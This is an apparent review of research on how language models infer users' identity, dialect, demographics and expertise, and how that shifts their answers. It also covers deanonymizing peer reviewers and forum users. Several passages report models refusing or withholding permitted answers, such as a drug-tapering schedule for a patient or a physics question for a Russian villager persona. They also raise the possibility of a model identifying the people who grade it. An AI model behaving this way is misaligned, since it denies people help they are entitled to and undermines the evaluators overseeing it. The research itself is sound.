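When given the title and abstract of the paper under review, Opus named the reviewer 2.0% of the time, compared with 28.4% when given the review itself. Many people are qualified to review any given paper, so the paper's subject rules out fewer candidates than the review does.

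The models cite both style and content in their explanations. Fable 5.2 attributed a story to Joyce Carol Oates based on its fragmentary sentences and its theme together. It identified one reviewer for a scientific journal from the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist argument about economic growth, and British spelling. British spelling alone suggests little more than a country, but here it helped rule out most of the few specialists who remained. Such explanations may not reflect how the model arrived at the name, but on the ICML reviews they were related to accuracy. Fable 5.2 was more often right when it cited technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and more often wrong when it cited the review's layout. Rewriting a text with another model lowers accuracy, but models can still name some authors.

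### How far to trust a confident answer

On the recent public texts, Fable 5.2 named the correct author 27% of the time, and its stated confidence helped show which answers to believe. It stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right, accounting for about four-fifths of all its correct answers. Only about 7% of the rest were right.

Other models' confidence was less useful. At the same threshold, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, while Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol were right just over half the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated at least 25% confidence in 72% of its answers, and 7% of those were right.

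Desai and colleagues overstate the results for most of these models when they conclude that confident answers are almost always right. They note that only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence, but this is a share of all answers, including the many unsure ones, so it isn't the error rate among confident answers. These figures also exclude the ICML reviews.

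### With web search or a pool of candidates

A model with web search can identify people without having memorized facts about them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a model with web search a description of each person based on their posts. The model correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, so 90% of the names it gave were correct.

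In another test, the system started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find each person's account in a fixed pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the threshold set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts, while an older method based on structured attributes found 0.1%. The task was only a little harder with a larger pool. When 90% of its matches were correct, the system found 68.3% of the accounts in a pool of 1,000 and 55.2% in the full pool.

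These systems relied mainly on what people wrote about, and less on how they wrote. They also used much more than a single text. In a test that matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, again at 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves of the data and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Models would probably succeed less often with people who are trying to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that users who publicly link their accounts may reveal more about themselves than others do, even after the obvious identifiers are removed. Every person in the matching tests above also had a true match in the pool. In a harder simulation with other Reddit data, only one person in 10,000 had a match, and a version of the system still found about 9% of those matches at 90% precision.

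### From peer reviewers to paid raters

Peer reviewers are evaluators, so the ICML result shows that removing an evaluator's name may not hide who they are from a model. A model that identified the person grading its answers could draw on that person's published opinions instead of inferring them from a party or an age group.

But reviewers are unusually easy to recognize because they publish under their own names, often on the subjects they review, and write hundreds of words of argument in each review. Most people who are paid to rate a model's answers have probably published little that the model could connect with them, which would put them among the unfamiliar writers whom Fable 5.2 almost never named. A rater who only clicks on the better of two answers writes no text for the model to recognize. Even among the six people who contributed their own reviews, Opus 5.5 named the two most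 senior on 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four on 23% of theirs.

The models were also answering a direct request for a name, and whether they gave one depended on the setup. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on 500 Reddit comments, a sample that over-represented familiar writers. It correctly named 181 authors when given a detailed prompt through the API, but only 22 when given a one-line question through Claude Code, mostly because it declined to answer. A model that gives no name may therefore still be able to identify the writer.

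A model that can name a writer may not use that information when the same person asks about something else. Testing this would require a cue swap with ordinary questions from people the model recognizes. Desai and colleagues measured only whether the models could name the author.

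## Experiments that change only the name, dialect or writing style

Cue swaps, which change only the hint about the asker, are older than language models. In matched-guise experiments, which date from around 1960, listeners judge speakers' character from recordings in two languages or dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a telephone version published in 1999, in which one person called the same landlords in standard American English, African American English and Chicano English. In mostly white neighbourhoods, the caller got appointments much less often when speaking African American or Chicano English.

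### What changes along with the cue

A name is the easiest cue to swap because the request stays the same. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) put a line giving the user's name, such as Tyrone, before each question and leave the question's wording unchanged. But a name can suggest social class as well as race.

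Changing the dialect also changes the wording of the request. In the same study, "I have had unexplained weight loss" becomes "I done had unexplained weight loss". As with Jin and colleagues' rewritten prompts, a different answer may reflect the informal tone or the model's poorer comprehension, rather than the writer's presumed race.

Several of the studies below use the same 2,019 tweets in African American English, which crowd workers rewrote in standard English. The rewriting changes spelling as well as grammar (for example, "cus" becomes "because"), so the standard version also looks more carefully written. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) instead adds documented features of the dialect, such as "ain't" and the habitual "be", to short texts without changing their content. This gives more control over what changes, but the result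 may not resemble anyone's real writing.

That study collected 144,402 responses from 19 models, but they came from only 15 pairs of self-introductions and 20 pairs of messages. Asking about the same pair thousands of times doesn't show what would happen with other texts. The study therefore averages the responses to each text and compares the two averages in each pair, so the effective sample size is 15 for self-introductions and 20 for messages.

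Researchers can also swap whole conversations written by different people. This method uses natural writing but gives the least control, because the conversations differ in topic and length as well as style.

### Judgments of people who write in African American English

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, brought the matched guise to language models. They placed a tweet in a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how much probability a model gave to various adjectives as the next word. If *t*ₐ is a tweet in African American English, *t*ₛ its standard English translation and *v* the surrounding sentence, they compared

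P(*x* | *v*(*t*ₐ)) with P(*x* | *v*(*t*ₛ))

for each adjective *x*. A higher probability after the dialect tweet means that the model associates the adjective more with people who write that way. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and used several wordings of the sentence. They also repeated the test with unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which is less controlled but closer to real life, and got similar results.

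The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose traits to describe ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among participants' top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. When the researchers named African Americans in the prompt, the models chose much more favourable adjectives. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose top adjectives were all positive when the prompt named the group and all negative when only the dialect indicated it.

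Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to make decisions about the writers. The models linked writers of African American English less strongly to jobs in general, and least of all to jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. The jobs most strongly linked to the dialect included cook, soldier and guard. The strength of the association explained about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

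In two imaginary trials, the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the African American English writers and 22.8% of the standard English writers. The tweets were unrelated to the crimes, so the overall rates have no sensible basis and only the gaps of 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points are informative.

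Poor comprehension of African American English is unlikely to explain these results. Larger models predicted text in the dialect better, yet they showed more prejudice against its writers. Neither Appalachian English nor text with random noise produced the same pattern. Each of eight features of African American English had an effect by itself, and the effect was larger in texts with more of these features.

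The experiment also suggests that training on human ratings can change what a model says about a group without changing how it responds to the group's dialect. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans, when the group was named, rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which was not trained this way, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which was. For the dialect, the average changed little, from −1.15 to −1.03. Hofmann and colleagues later write that models trained this way have stronger covert prejudice, but their test found no significant change. The comparison involves only two models, which may differ in other ways.

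In all of these tests, the model judges a writer, and dialect affects its judgment. But a model could hold such associations and still give the writer the same medical advice as anyone else.

### Newer models and other varieties of English

GPT-4 is now an old model, but the associations have not disappeared from later ones. Abdullah and Orji tested ten open-weight models on 260 sentences, each in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The prompts presented the writer as a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective, such as "reliable" or "messy", they calculated

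*q*(adjective) = score(adjective | dialect) − score(adjective | standard American English),

where the score is the logarithm of the adjective's probability, adjusted for its length. A positive *q* for a negative adjective counts against the dialect. In all ten models, African American English and Nigerian Pidgin attracted more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin did worst overall.

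Nigerian Standard English signals the same nationality and race as Pidgin but has the prestige of educated speech. The models favored it over standard American English when judging tenants but disfavored it when judging people for more personal relationships. If the models were reacting only to Nigerian identity, the results for the two varieties would not differ so much, so prestige probably matters too. But a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, which may exaggerate the features that models associate with each variety, even though two native speakers checked them.

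*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2,019 tweets. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models gave the African American English versions worse ratings when they were given each tweet alone, and the gap widened when they were given both versions together. Other versions of Llama didn't show this widening consistently. The effect of comparison matters for a system that ranks job applicants, but a chatbot usually receives only one person's writing.

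Some of the traits, such as "articulate" and "sophisticated", describe the writing as much as the writer. A model that calls an informal tweet unsophisticated may not be assuming anything about the person who wrote it. Lower ratings for intelligence are harder to explain this way.

Naming the dialect made the ratings even more unequal, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' earlier result. But Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group without showing the model any dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect and also showed the tweet. A model could describe African Americans favorably in general and still rate a tweet lower once a label confirms its dialect.

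### Real conversations before identical questions

The experiment by Kearney and colleagues used real conversations, so it can help show whether ordinary users get different answers, a question that studies of tweets leave open. The conversations came from PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,396 people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. The researchers gave Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion) every combination of conversation and question. They recorded the probability of each answer for yes-or-no questions and the salary in dollars for questions about pay.

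The researchers tried to rule out legitimate differences by choosing questions whose answers should not depend on the asker. A doctor checked that the medical symptoms called for the same advice regardless of demographics. The questions about benefits gave all the facts relevant to eligibility, and those about pay gave the job, employer, location, education and experience. The researchers then checked whether the answers were consistent across groups, not whether they were correct.

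This approach depends on the questions being neutral. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, who reused the questions in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), caution that symptoms can mean different things in men and women. Extreme tiredness with nausea, for example, can signal a heart attack in a woman. This is less of a concern for questions about pay and benefits, which contain the relevant facts.

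The table shows the main differences in the average answer, with white users and men as the points of comparison.

| Question | By ethnicity | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| What salary to ask for | Lower for non-white users | Higher for women (Llama) and non-binary users (Qwen) |
| Whether to seek medical care | "Yes" more often for most non-white groups, less often for users of mixed ethnicity | "Yes" less often for non-binary users (Qwen) |
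| Legal rights | More favourable to Black users, less to users of mixed ethnicity (Qwen) | More favourable to women and non-binary users (Llama) |
| Eligibility for benefits | Less consistent | "Yes" less often for women and non-binary users |
| Politically charged facts | More liberal for Hispanic users, more conservative for Black users | More liberal for women and non-binary users |

Older users were less likely to be advised to see a doctor, and they got more conservative answers and lower salary recommendations. The two models tended to favour the same groups on medical questions (a correlation of 0.68) and political ones (0.81), but on legal questions they tended to favour opposite groups (−0.52).

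The average differences were small. The largest for salary was just over $400. For the other subjects, the published charts by gender and ethnicity show differences of only up to about 0.1 in log-odds, which would move a probability of 50% to about 52.5%. In some areas, more than half of the questions still showed statistically significant differences, because thousands of conversations per question make even a tiny difference detectable. The shift on an individual question could be larger than the average, since shifts in opposite directions cancel out when averaged.

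The medical and legal questions were also unusually easy to influence, because Kearney and colleagues kept the ones each model was most uncertain about. The share of affected questions would probably be lower among questions with an obvious answer.

The political results are the closest to sycophancy, because an answer that fits a group's usual politics might be an attempt to please the asker. Among Americans, women and Hispanic people have tended to lean more Democratic than men and white people, and the answers differed in the same direction. Black Americans lean Democratic much more strongly, but Black users got the more conservative answers. This may be because the vast majority of the Black participants came from Africa. When comparing ethnic groups, the researchers controlled for age, gender and the type of conversation, but not for region of birth. The results for Black users may therefore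 reflect regional English or local concerns, and are weak evidence of how the models treat Black Americans.

Kearney and colleagues also didn't separate writing style from topic, and some participants may have stated their identity outright. Many of the conversations were designed to cover values or controversial subjects, so a participant could have told the model their politics just before the factual question. The study shows that real people's earlier conversations change later answers in ways that correlate with their demographics, but it doesn't establish that writing style is the cause.

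### A stated profile or a line of dialect

Real conversations mix explicit and indirect cues about the user. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tried to separate them. Earlier work had found that models serve users worse when a short biography describes them as less educated or foreign, and Haq and Saldías asked whether dialect alone would have a similar effect.

Researchers gave Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B more than 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and asked for a one-sentence response. In the explicit condition, the instruction began with a profile of a Black, white or Singaporean man who works as a sales executive. In the implicit condition, the instruction had no profile and was written in African American English, Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) or plain standard English. The Wikipedia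 text stayed the same throughout.

Qwen never refused. The table shows the results for Gemma, with 2,201 prompts in each row.

| Instruction | Not completed | Outright refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain standard English, no profile | 4.5% | 5 |
| African American English, no profile | 5.4% | 3 |
| Singlish, no profile | 0.8% | 2 |
| White profile | 20.7% | 15 |
| Black profile | 28.9% | 7 |
| Singaporean profile | 18.8% | 6 |

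Haq and Saldías call the low figures for dialect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that it gets requests past the model's safety training. The table doesn't support this for African American English, which did slightly worse than the plain instruction. The large difference is between prompts with a profile and prompts without one. Even the white profile raised the rate by 16 points over the plain instruction. The Black profile raised it by 8 more, and only those 8 points are a difference between racial groups.

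The label "refusal" is also misleading. Of the 1,743 responses that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals, 1,705 (98%) were replies such as requests for the full prompt, and 38 were outright refusals. The Black profile drew fewer outright refusals than the white one. A more likely explanation than a safety filter is that the model took the unfinished sentence for an incomplete message, and did so more often when the user had introduced himself. The results therefore give little reason to think that stating a race activates safety rules that dialect bypasses. Still, being asked to clarify is an inconvenience that Black users who state their race should not face more often.

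Differences in the quality of the answers were tiny. Haq and Saldías scored each answer by how similar its meaning was to the original Wikipedia text, and scores were typically around 0.88. Answers for the Black profile scored 0.008 lower than those for the white one. Compared with answers for the plain instruction, those for African American English scored 0.003 lower and those for Singlish 0.007 higher. Similarity to Wikipedia is a poor measure of accuracy, because a fluent answer with the wrong date can score well.

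They also report that dialect made the answers blunter and more negative. On a scale from 0 to 1, the negativity score was 0.006 higher for African American English than for the plain instruction, and 0.016 higher for Singlish. They illustrate the change with two phrases about a former congressman's conviction and prison term. But in their appendix, one phrase comes from Qwen's answer to the plain instruction, and the other appears in Gemma's answers to both the dialect instruction and the white profile.

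One synthetic instruction represented all of African American English, and as printed it contains the phrase "hit with a me a quick lil'", which is garbled in any dialect. Because each dialect had only one instruction, the study can't separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of the particular wording. Haq and Saldías acknowledge that their dialect cues are synthetic and that the results may not apply to real speakers.

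### Several cues to the same group

If a model treated Black users in a single way, every reliable cue that a user is Black should change its answers similarly. Tonneau and colleagues tested this with four kinds of cue: a name, African American English, an earlier conversation, and an explicit label such as "User is a Black male". They expanded Kearney and colleagues' questions about health, pay and legal rights into a set of more than 14,000 and ran 14.8 million prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

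For each question, they calculated how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without any cue. They then correlated the shifts from different cues across questions. A correlation near 1 means that two cues moved the answers to the same questions in the same direction.

| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists, same race | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different datasets, same race | 0.92 |
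| Names and explicit labels, same race | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues, same race | 0.70 |
| African American English and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same kind of cue, Black and white users | 0.98 |

In the last row, a Black name and a white name had almost the same effect, so most of the effect came from including a name and little from the race it suggested. This is the most serious problem for single-cue studies, because an experimenter who compared a Black name with no name could easily mistake the effect of having any name for an effect of race.

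Tonneau and colleagues then compared outcomes for Black and white users in each of the nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, Black users had better outcomes with at least one cue and white users had better outcomes with another, with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The same was true of men and women. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for example, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers than white users with some cues and less favourable answers with others.

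They also report that a single cue gave a difference in the opposite direction from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. They conclude that a study with one cue would get the direction wrong in a quarter to a third of cases, which assumes that the majority is right. If each cue's direction were random, about a third would still differ from the majority, so the figure for race is what we would expect if the cues had no common direction. The reversals with separate confidence intervals are better evidence, because they show cues with measurable effects in opposite directions.

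The results for dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations, and those for conversations differed in five. The choice of baseline may partly explain the dialect results. Tonneau and colleagues compared African American English with standard English, which people of every race use, because they had no equivalent dialect that signals a white user without also signalling a region or class.

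Weeber and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more models and a wider range of tasks. They used six cues to convey a user's gender, ethnicity or age. Four were a name or an explicit statement, placed either in the system prompt (background instructions that the user normally doesn't see) or in the user's own message. The other two were past conversations, taken either from real people or from a language model. They collected 10.5 million responses from seven models in the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-4o families. The tasks were answering Kearney and colleagues' questions, judging whether medical claims are true, deciding who was at fault in personal disputes posted on Reddit, and writing about political issues.

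Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues. These results seem to conflict with those of Tonneau and colleagues because the two studies correlated different things. Weeber and colleagues used the answers themselves, and a question that almost always gets a "yes" will get one under every cue. Tonneau and colleagues used only the change that the cue produced, which removes this built-in agreement.

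The choice of cue mattered much more for conclusions about whether the models treat groups differently. Across 24 combinations of task and attribute, a name in the system prompt produced a significant difference between groups in only one, while an explicit statement in the user's message did so in 20. Real conversations produced significant differences in nine, and in seven of those nine, no other cue led to exactly the same differences.

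The direction of the effect could also change. When the user stated an older age, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher and advised medical care over 10 percentage points more often. Kearney and colleagues had found the opposite for both salaries and medical advice when they compared older and younger people's conversations. Their study used different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but the questions came from the same set. A plausible reason is that a stated older age suggests experience and health risks, while a conversation conveys age only through topics and style that also carry other information.

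Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats an explicit statement of an attribute, such as age, as a request to take it into account. A person who writes "I am 60" before asking about pay may well want an answer for a 60-year-old. Experiments that use explicit statements may therefore overestimate how much a model adapts to people who never mention their age.

### Different answers without recognition

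The cues also differ in how clearly they point to a group. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to classify the user in each prompt as Black, white or unknown. The table shows how often two of the models recognized a Black user from each cue.

| Cue to a Black user | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Name, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
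| Earlier conversation | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The models may have inferred more than they stated, particularly GPT-5.2, which usually answered "unknown" when it had no cue. Still, the low figure for conversations makes it doubtful that a guess about race explains the ethnic differences that Kearney and colleagues found. The topics and style of the conversations could have changed the answers directly.

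A model's answer can depend on a cue without any sign that the model has inferred the user's attribute, and OLMo is the clearest case. It never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of any other model tested. Compared with the same questions in standard English, dialect raised the rate of favourable answers by 4% and 8% in two of the tasks and changed the third outcome by 8% in the other direction. By Jin and colleagues' definition, this would not be implicit personalization.

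Cues in the text may also affect answers directly, rather than through the race the model infers, by changing how difficult the text is to read. African American English lowered the prompts' score on a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length, while earlier conversations raised it. In a regression, this score predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, and the race the model inferred was a significant predictor in seven. For example, GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,240 more in salary when it inferred that the user was Black rather than white, but its inferences had no significant relation to its medical or legal advice.

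Tonneau and colleagues take this as evidence that answers follow the race the model infers more closely than the race the experimenter intended. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models recognized Black users mainly from explicit labels, so the coefficient for inferred race may mostly reflect how they respond to labels. The readability score has a similar problem, since it also reflects every other difference between a dialect and a long conversation.

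### From one cue to a difference between groups

These findings don't mean that models ignore who is asking. Answers changed with the cue in every study here that tested them. What a single cue swap can't provide is the average difference in treatment between two groups, because members of a group don't all give off the same cues. If the effects of different cues simply add up, the difference between groups A and B is

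Σ [P(*c* | A) − P(*c* | B)] × *e*(*c*),

where the sum runs over all cues *c*, P(*c* | A) is the share of group A whose text contains the cue, and *e*(*c*) is how much the cue changes the answer. A cue swap measures *e*(*c*) for one cue.

Suppose that a dialect feature lowers the recommended salary by $500, and that 30% of group A and 5% of group B use it. The feature alone creates an average gap of $125 between the groups. If a topic that raises the recommendation by $500 appears in the messages of 35% of group A and 10% of group B, the average gap disappears. People who use the dialect feature without mentioning the topic still get a recommendation that is $500 lower.

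Experiments with real conversations come closer to measuring the combined effect of all the cues, because each participant brings their own mixture. They can't show which cue is responsible, and their results apply only to people like the participants. So far they suggest that average differences are small. Kearney and colleagues found shifts of a few hundred dollars or a few percentage points at most, and Tonneau and colleagues found that outcomes for Black and white users were usually nearly equal when the cue was an earlier conversation. Dialect and explicit labels more often produced clear gaps, so people who write in a marked dialect or state their identity may get answers that differ more than the group averages suggest.

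## Answers to people who seem less educated or less expert

People often want a model to take their expertise into account, unlike their race or gender. A doctor and a patient who ask about the same drug need different explanations. But the drug's known side effects are the same whoever asks, so a model that lists them correctly for the doctor and wrongly for the patient is not usefully adapting its explanation.

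When a user seems inexpert, a model can state the same facts in simpler words, choose different facts, or answer less accurately or not at all. Simpler wording is usually harmless, and different facts may be too, depending on what the model leaves out, but lower accuracy is a fault.

### Which facts a model includes

Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured the content of models' answers to questions about quitting smoking. They gave six commercial models twelve short self-descriptions, which combined four ages with three levels of expertise. The 40-year-old, for example, was an office manager with no medical background, someone who had read about ways of quitting, or a lung specialist. A program checked each answer for seven kinds of fact, such as nicotine replacement, withdrawal symptoms and telephone quit-lines.

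Experts got fewer of these facts than novices in five of the six models. The gap was widest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave novices an average of 4.17 of the seven facts and experts 2.74. In GPT-5.5, experts got slightly more (4.92 against 4.72). Leaving out the basics may suit a lung specialist. One of the expert personas, a retired pharmacist, said outright that they already knew the drugs. The personas also differed in smoking history, and a program that matches phrases may miss facts stated in technical language.

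Age made a larger difference. GPT-5.5 named prescription medicines in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of its answers to 40- and 68-year-olds. Some difference is appropriate because US regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents.

Yousefi and colleagues propose a "factual floor", a set of core facts that every user should get when they are relevant, while the model can still change its tone and vocabulary. A system prompt setting this floor narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults by 25 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, but some models gave more facts in total and others gave fewer. Yousefi and colleagues concede that a sound floor would have to take age into account.

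### Stated education and factual accuracy

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) put a biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They reported that models were less truthful with the uneducated user. Sycophancy is likely to appear on TruthfulQA, because a model that assumes such a user believes a myth must answer wrongly to agree with them. But the models were not public, and the study didn't report how they performed without a biography.

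Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) extended the test to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They used all 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ dataset, all multiple-choice. The user biographies differed in education, command of English and country. One user was a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and another was Jimmy from small-town Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'".

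On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude and Llama were all significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they were given no user biography. On SciQ, Claude did significantly worse for both less educated users, Llama did so only for the one who was also a non-native speaker, and GPT-4 did so for neither. Among highly educated users, country mainly affected Claude's accuracy. On TruthfulQA, Claude scored 72% and 76% for two Iranian users, 78% with no biography, and 81% and 82% for two Chinese users.

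These biographies combine a stated level of education with dialect and grammatical errors, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies are caricatures. A better-controlled comparison used pairs of biographies with similar language and identical hobbies, which differed in little besides education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
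|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Claude scored about 2 points lower on each test for the less educated American user than for the more educated one. For the Iranian user, the gap was 11 points on TruthfulQA and 25 on SciQ. Adding any biography lowered Llama's SciQ scores by 12 to 23 points, and it did worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one. Comparing results only with the no-biography condition would therefore be misleading, as it would be for names in Tonneau and colleagues' study.

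Some of Claude's errors were refusals. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.8% from educated foreign users and 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models refused less than 2% for every group. When the biography described a Russian villager, Claude said it wasn't comfortable discussing which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat, though it answered "nuclear" when there was no biography.

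Poole-Dayan and colleagues also checked responses by hand and judged 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. In several of the printed examples, Claude imitates the user's English, and in one it talks about life in "my village" as if it were the user. Because the prompt gave a first-person biography before the question, Claude may have continued in character and answered as that person would. That would lower its accuracy even if it made no judgment about what the user could understand or check.

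Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to reproduce Perez and colleagues' result in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* and did not find the effect. They tested six models on 750 hand-checked reasoning tasks, each preceded by a biography like those Perez and colleagues used. Average accuracy fell by about 1% with either biography, and the difference between the two was not significant. Both this study and Poole-Dayan and colleagues' tested Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, so their disagreement probably comes from the questions or the biographies. The questions may matter because arithmetic and common-sense puzzles involve fewer popular myths that a model could repeat.

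No one appears to have published a repeat of these tests on current models. The accuracy gap may have closed, since GPT-4 already showed no gap with the matched biographies, but the more recent studies measure other things.

### Expertise inferred from wording

Few people state their expertise when they ask a question, so a model usually has to infer it from their vocabulary, errors and phrasing. Some systems are designed to do this. *ExPerT* (2026) adapts answers to the expertise it infers from a user's phrasing and typing, and acknowledges that wrong guesses could systematically disadvantage people who type or write in unusual ways. *Towards Conversational Development Environments* (2025) describes an assistant for planning software that judges expertise partly by how fluent the user's messages are, so it could mistake an expert with imperfect English for a beginner.

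The clearest accuracy gap is in medicine. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell each of 1,000 cases from US medical licensing questions in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices. One patient spoke about money and work, the other about family and tradition. An automated check confirmed that the retellings kept every original fact. Twelve open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, then answered the exam questions. They were right 63.5% of the time with the clinician's version, and 54.6% and 53.1% with the patients' versions. Every model was less accurate with each patient's version than with the clinician's.

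In one case, the clinical version says that a patient with Pick's disease, a form of dementia, has no hallucinations. In one of the patient's versions, he says he does not see phantoms or spirits that are not there. Eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis from the clinical version. Given the patient's version, two did, and most chose a different dementia known for visual hallucinations.

The versions differ in more than voice. The patients' accounts are more than twice as long, are in the first person and usually add details. The model that wrote them also ran at a setting that produces more varied text. In 84 cases it happened to append the whole original text to the patient's account, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical version. Missing facts can't explain the lower accuracy in those cases, but distraction by the extra material could.

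Other results from the study suggest that the models misunderstood the patients' accounts, rather than inferring that the patients were uneducated and treating them accordingly. Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke narrowed the gap by only 14%. When the 11 models that could do so rewrote the account as a clinical note and then answered from the note, the gap fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points. In a sample that Singh and colleagues examined more closely, the remaining gap disappeared once they accounted for facts lost in the rewriting.

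Language errors have a smaller effect in writing tasks. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated real Chinese prompts into English at controlled levels of fluency and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated moderately (0.55) with human judges' scores. Each one-point improvement on a four-point fluency scale raised the score by 0.04 to 0.14 points, depending on the aspect of fluency. Going from the worst to the best level on one aspect would therefore add at most about 0.4 points.

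Content, meaning how relevant and developed the prompt's ideas were, had one of the larger effects, and a thin prompt gives any model less to work with. Spelling and punctuation also mattered. But when Zhou and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse answers, which is hard to explain if the models gave poorer answers to anyone with weak English. The scores also measure writing quality, not factual accuracy.

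A model may also withhold information from people who don't sound like professionals. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) includes 22 pairs of medical requests, one from a patient and one from a doctor, that describe much the same problem. In one pair, the patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left, can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks and asks how to taper the dose. Claude Opus 4.6 gave no tapering schedule in any of five answers, though it warned that stopping suddenly is dangerous. When a psychiatrist asked about such a patient, it gave a schedule all five times.

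Averaged over five models, answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse than answers to doctors on a 0-to-4 scale of harmful omission. The size of the gap depends heavily on which model does the scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap of 0.65 when it judged its own answers and 0.06 when Gemini 3 Flash judged them. Llama 4 had a gap of 0.38 with Claude as the judge and 0.83 with Gemini.

On a checklist of necessary actions, the gap between patients and doctors was mainly in actions likely to conflict with safety training, such as providing the tapering schedule. The models scored 68.9% with patients and 82.0% with doctors on those actions, compared with 71.2% and 72.9% on the others. Claude Opus 4.6 graded this too, and the figures come from only eight pairs.

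The doctors' versions state a profession and also change the wording and some clinical details, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of sounding like a layperson. A psychiatrist can also supervise a taper, which may justify part of the difference. Gringras deliberately chose situations that make models cautious, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary medical questions.

### When the grader can't catch the error

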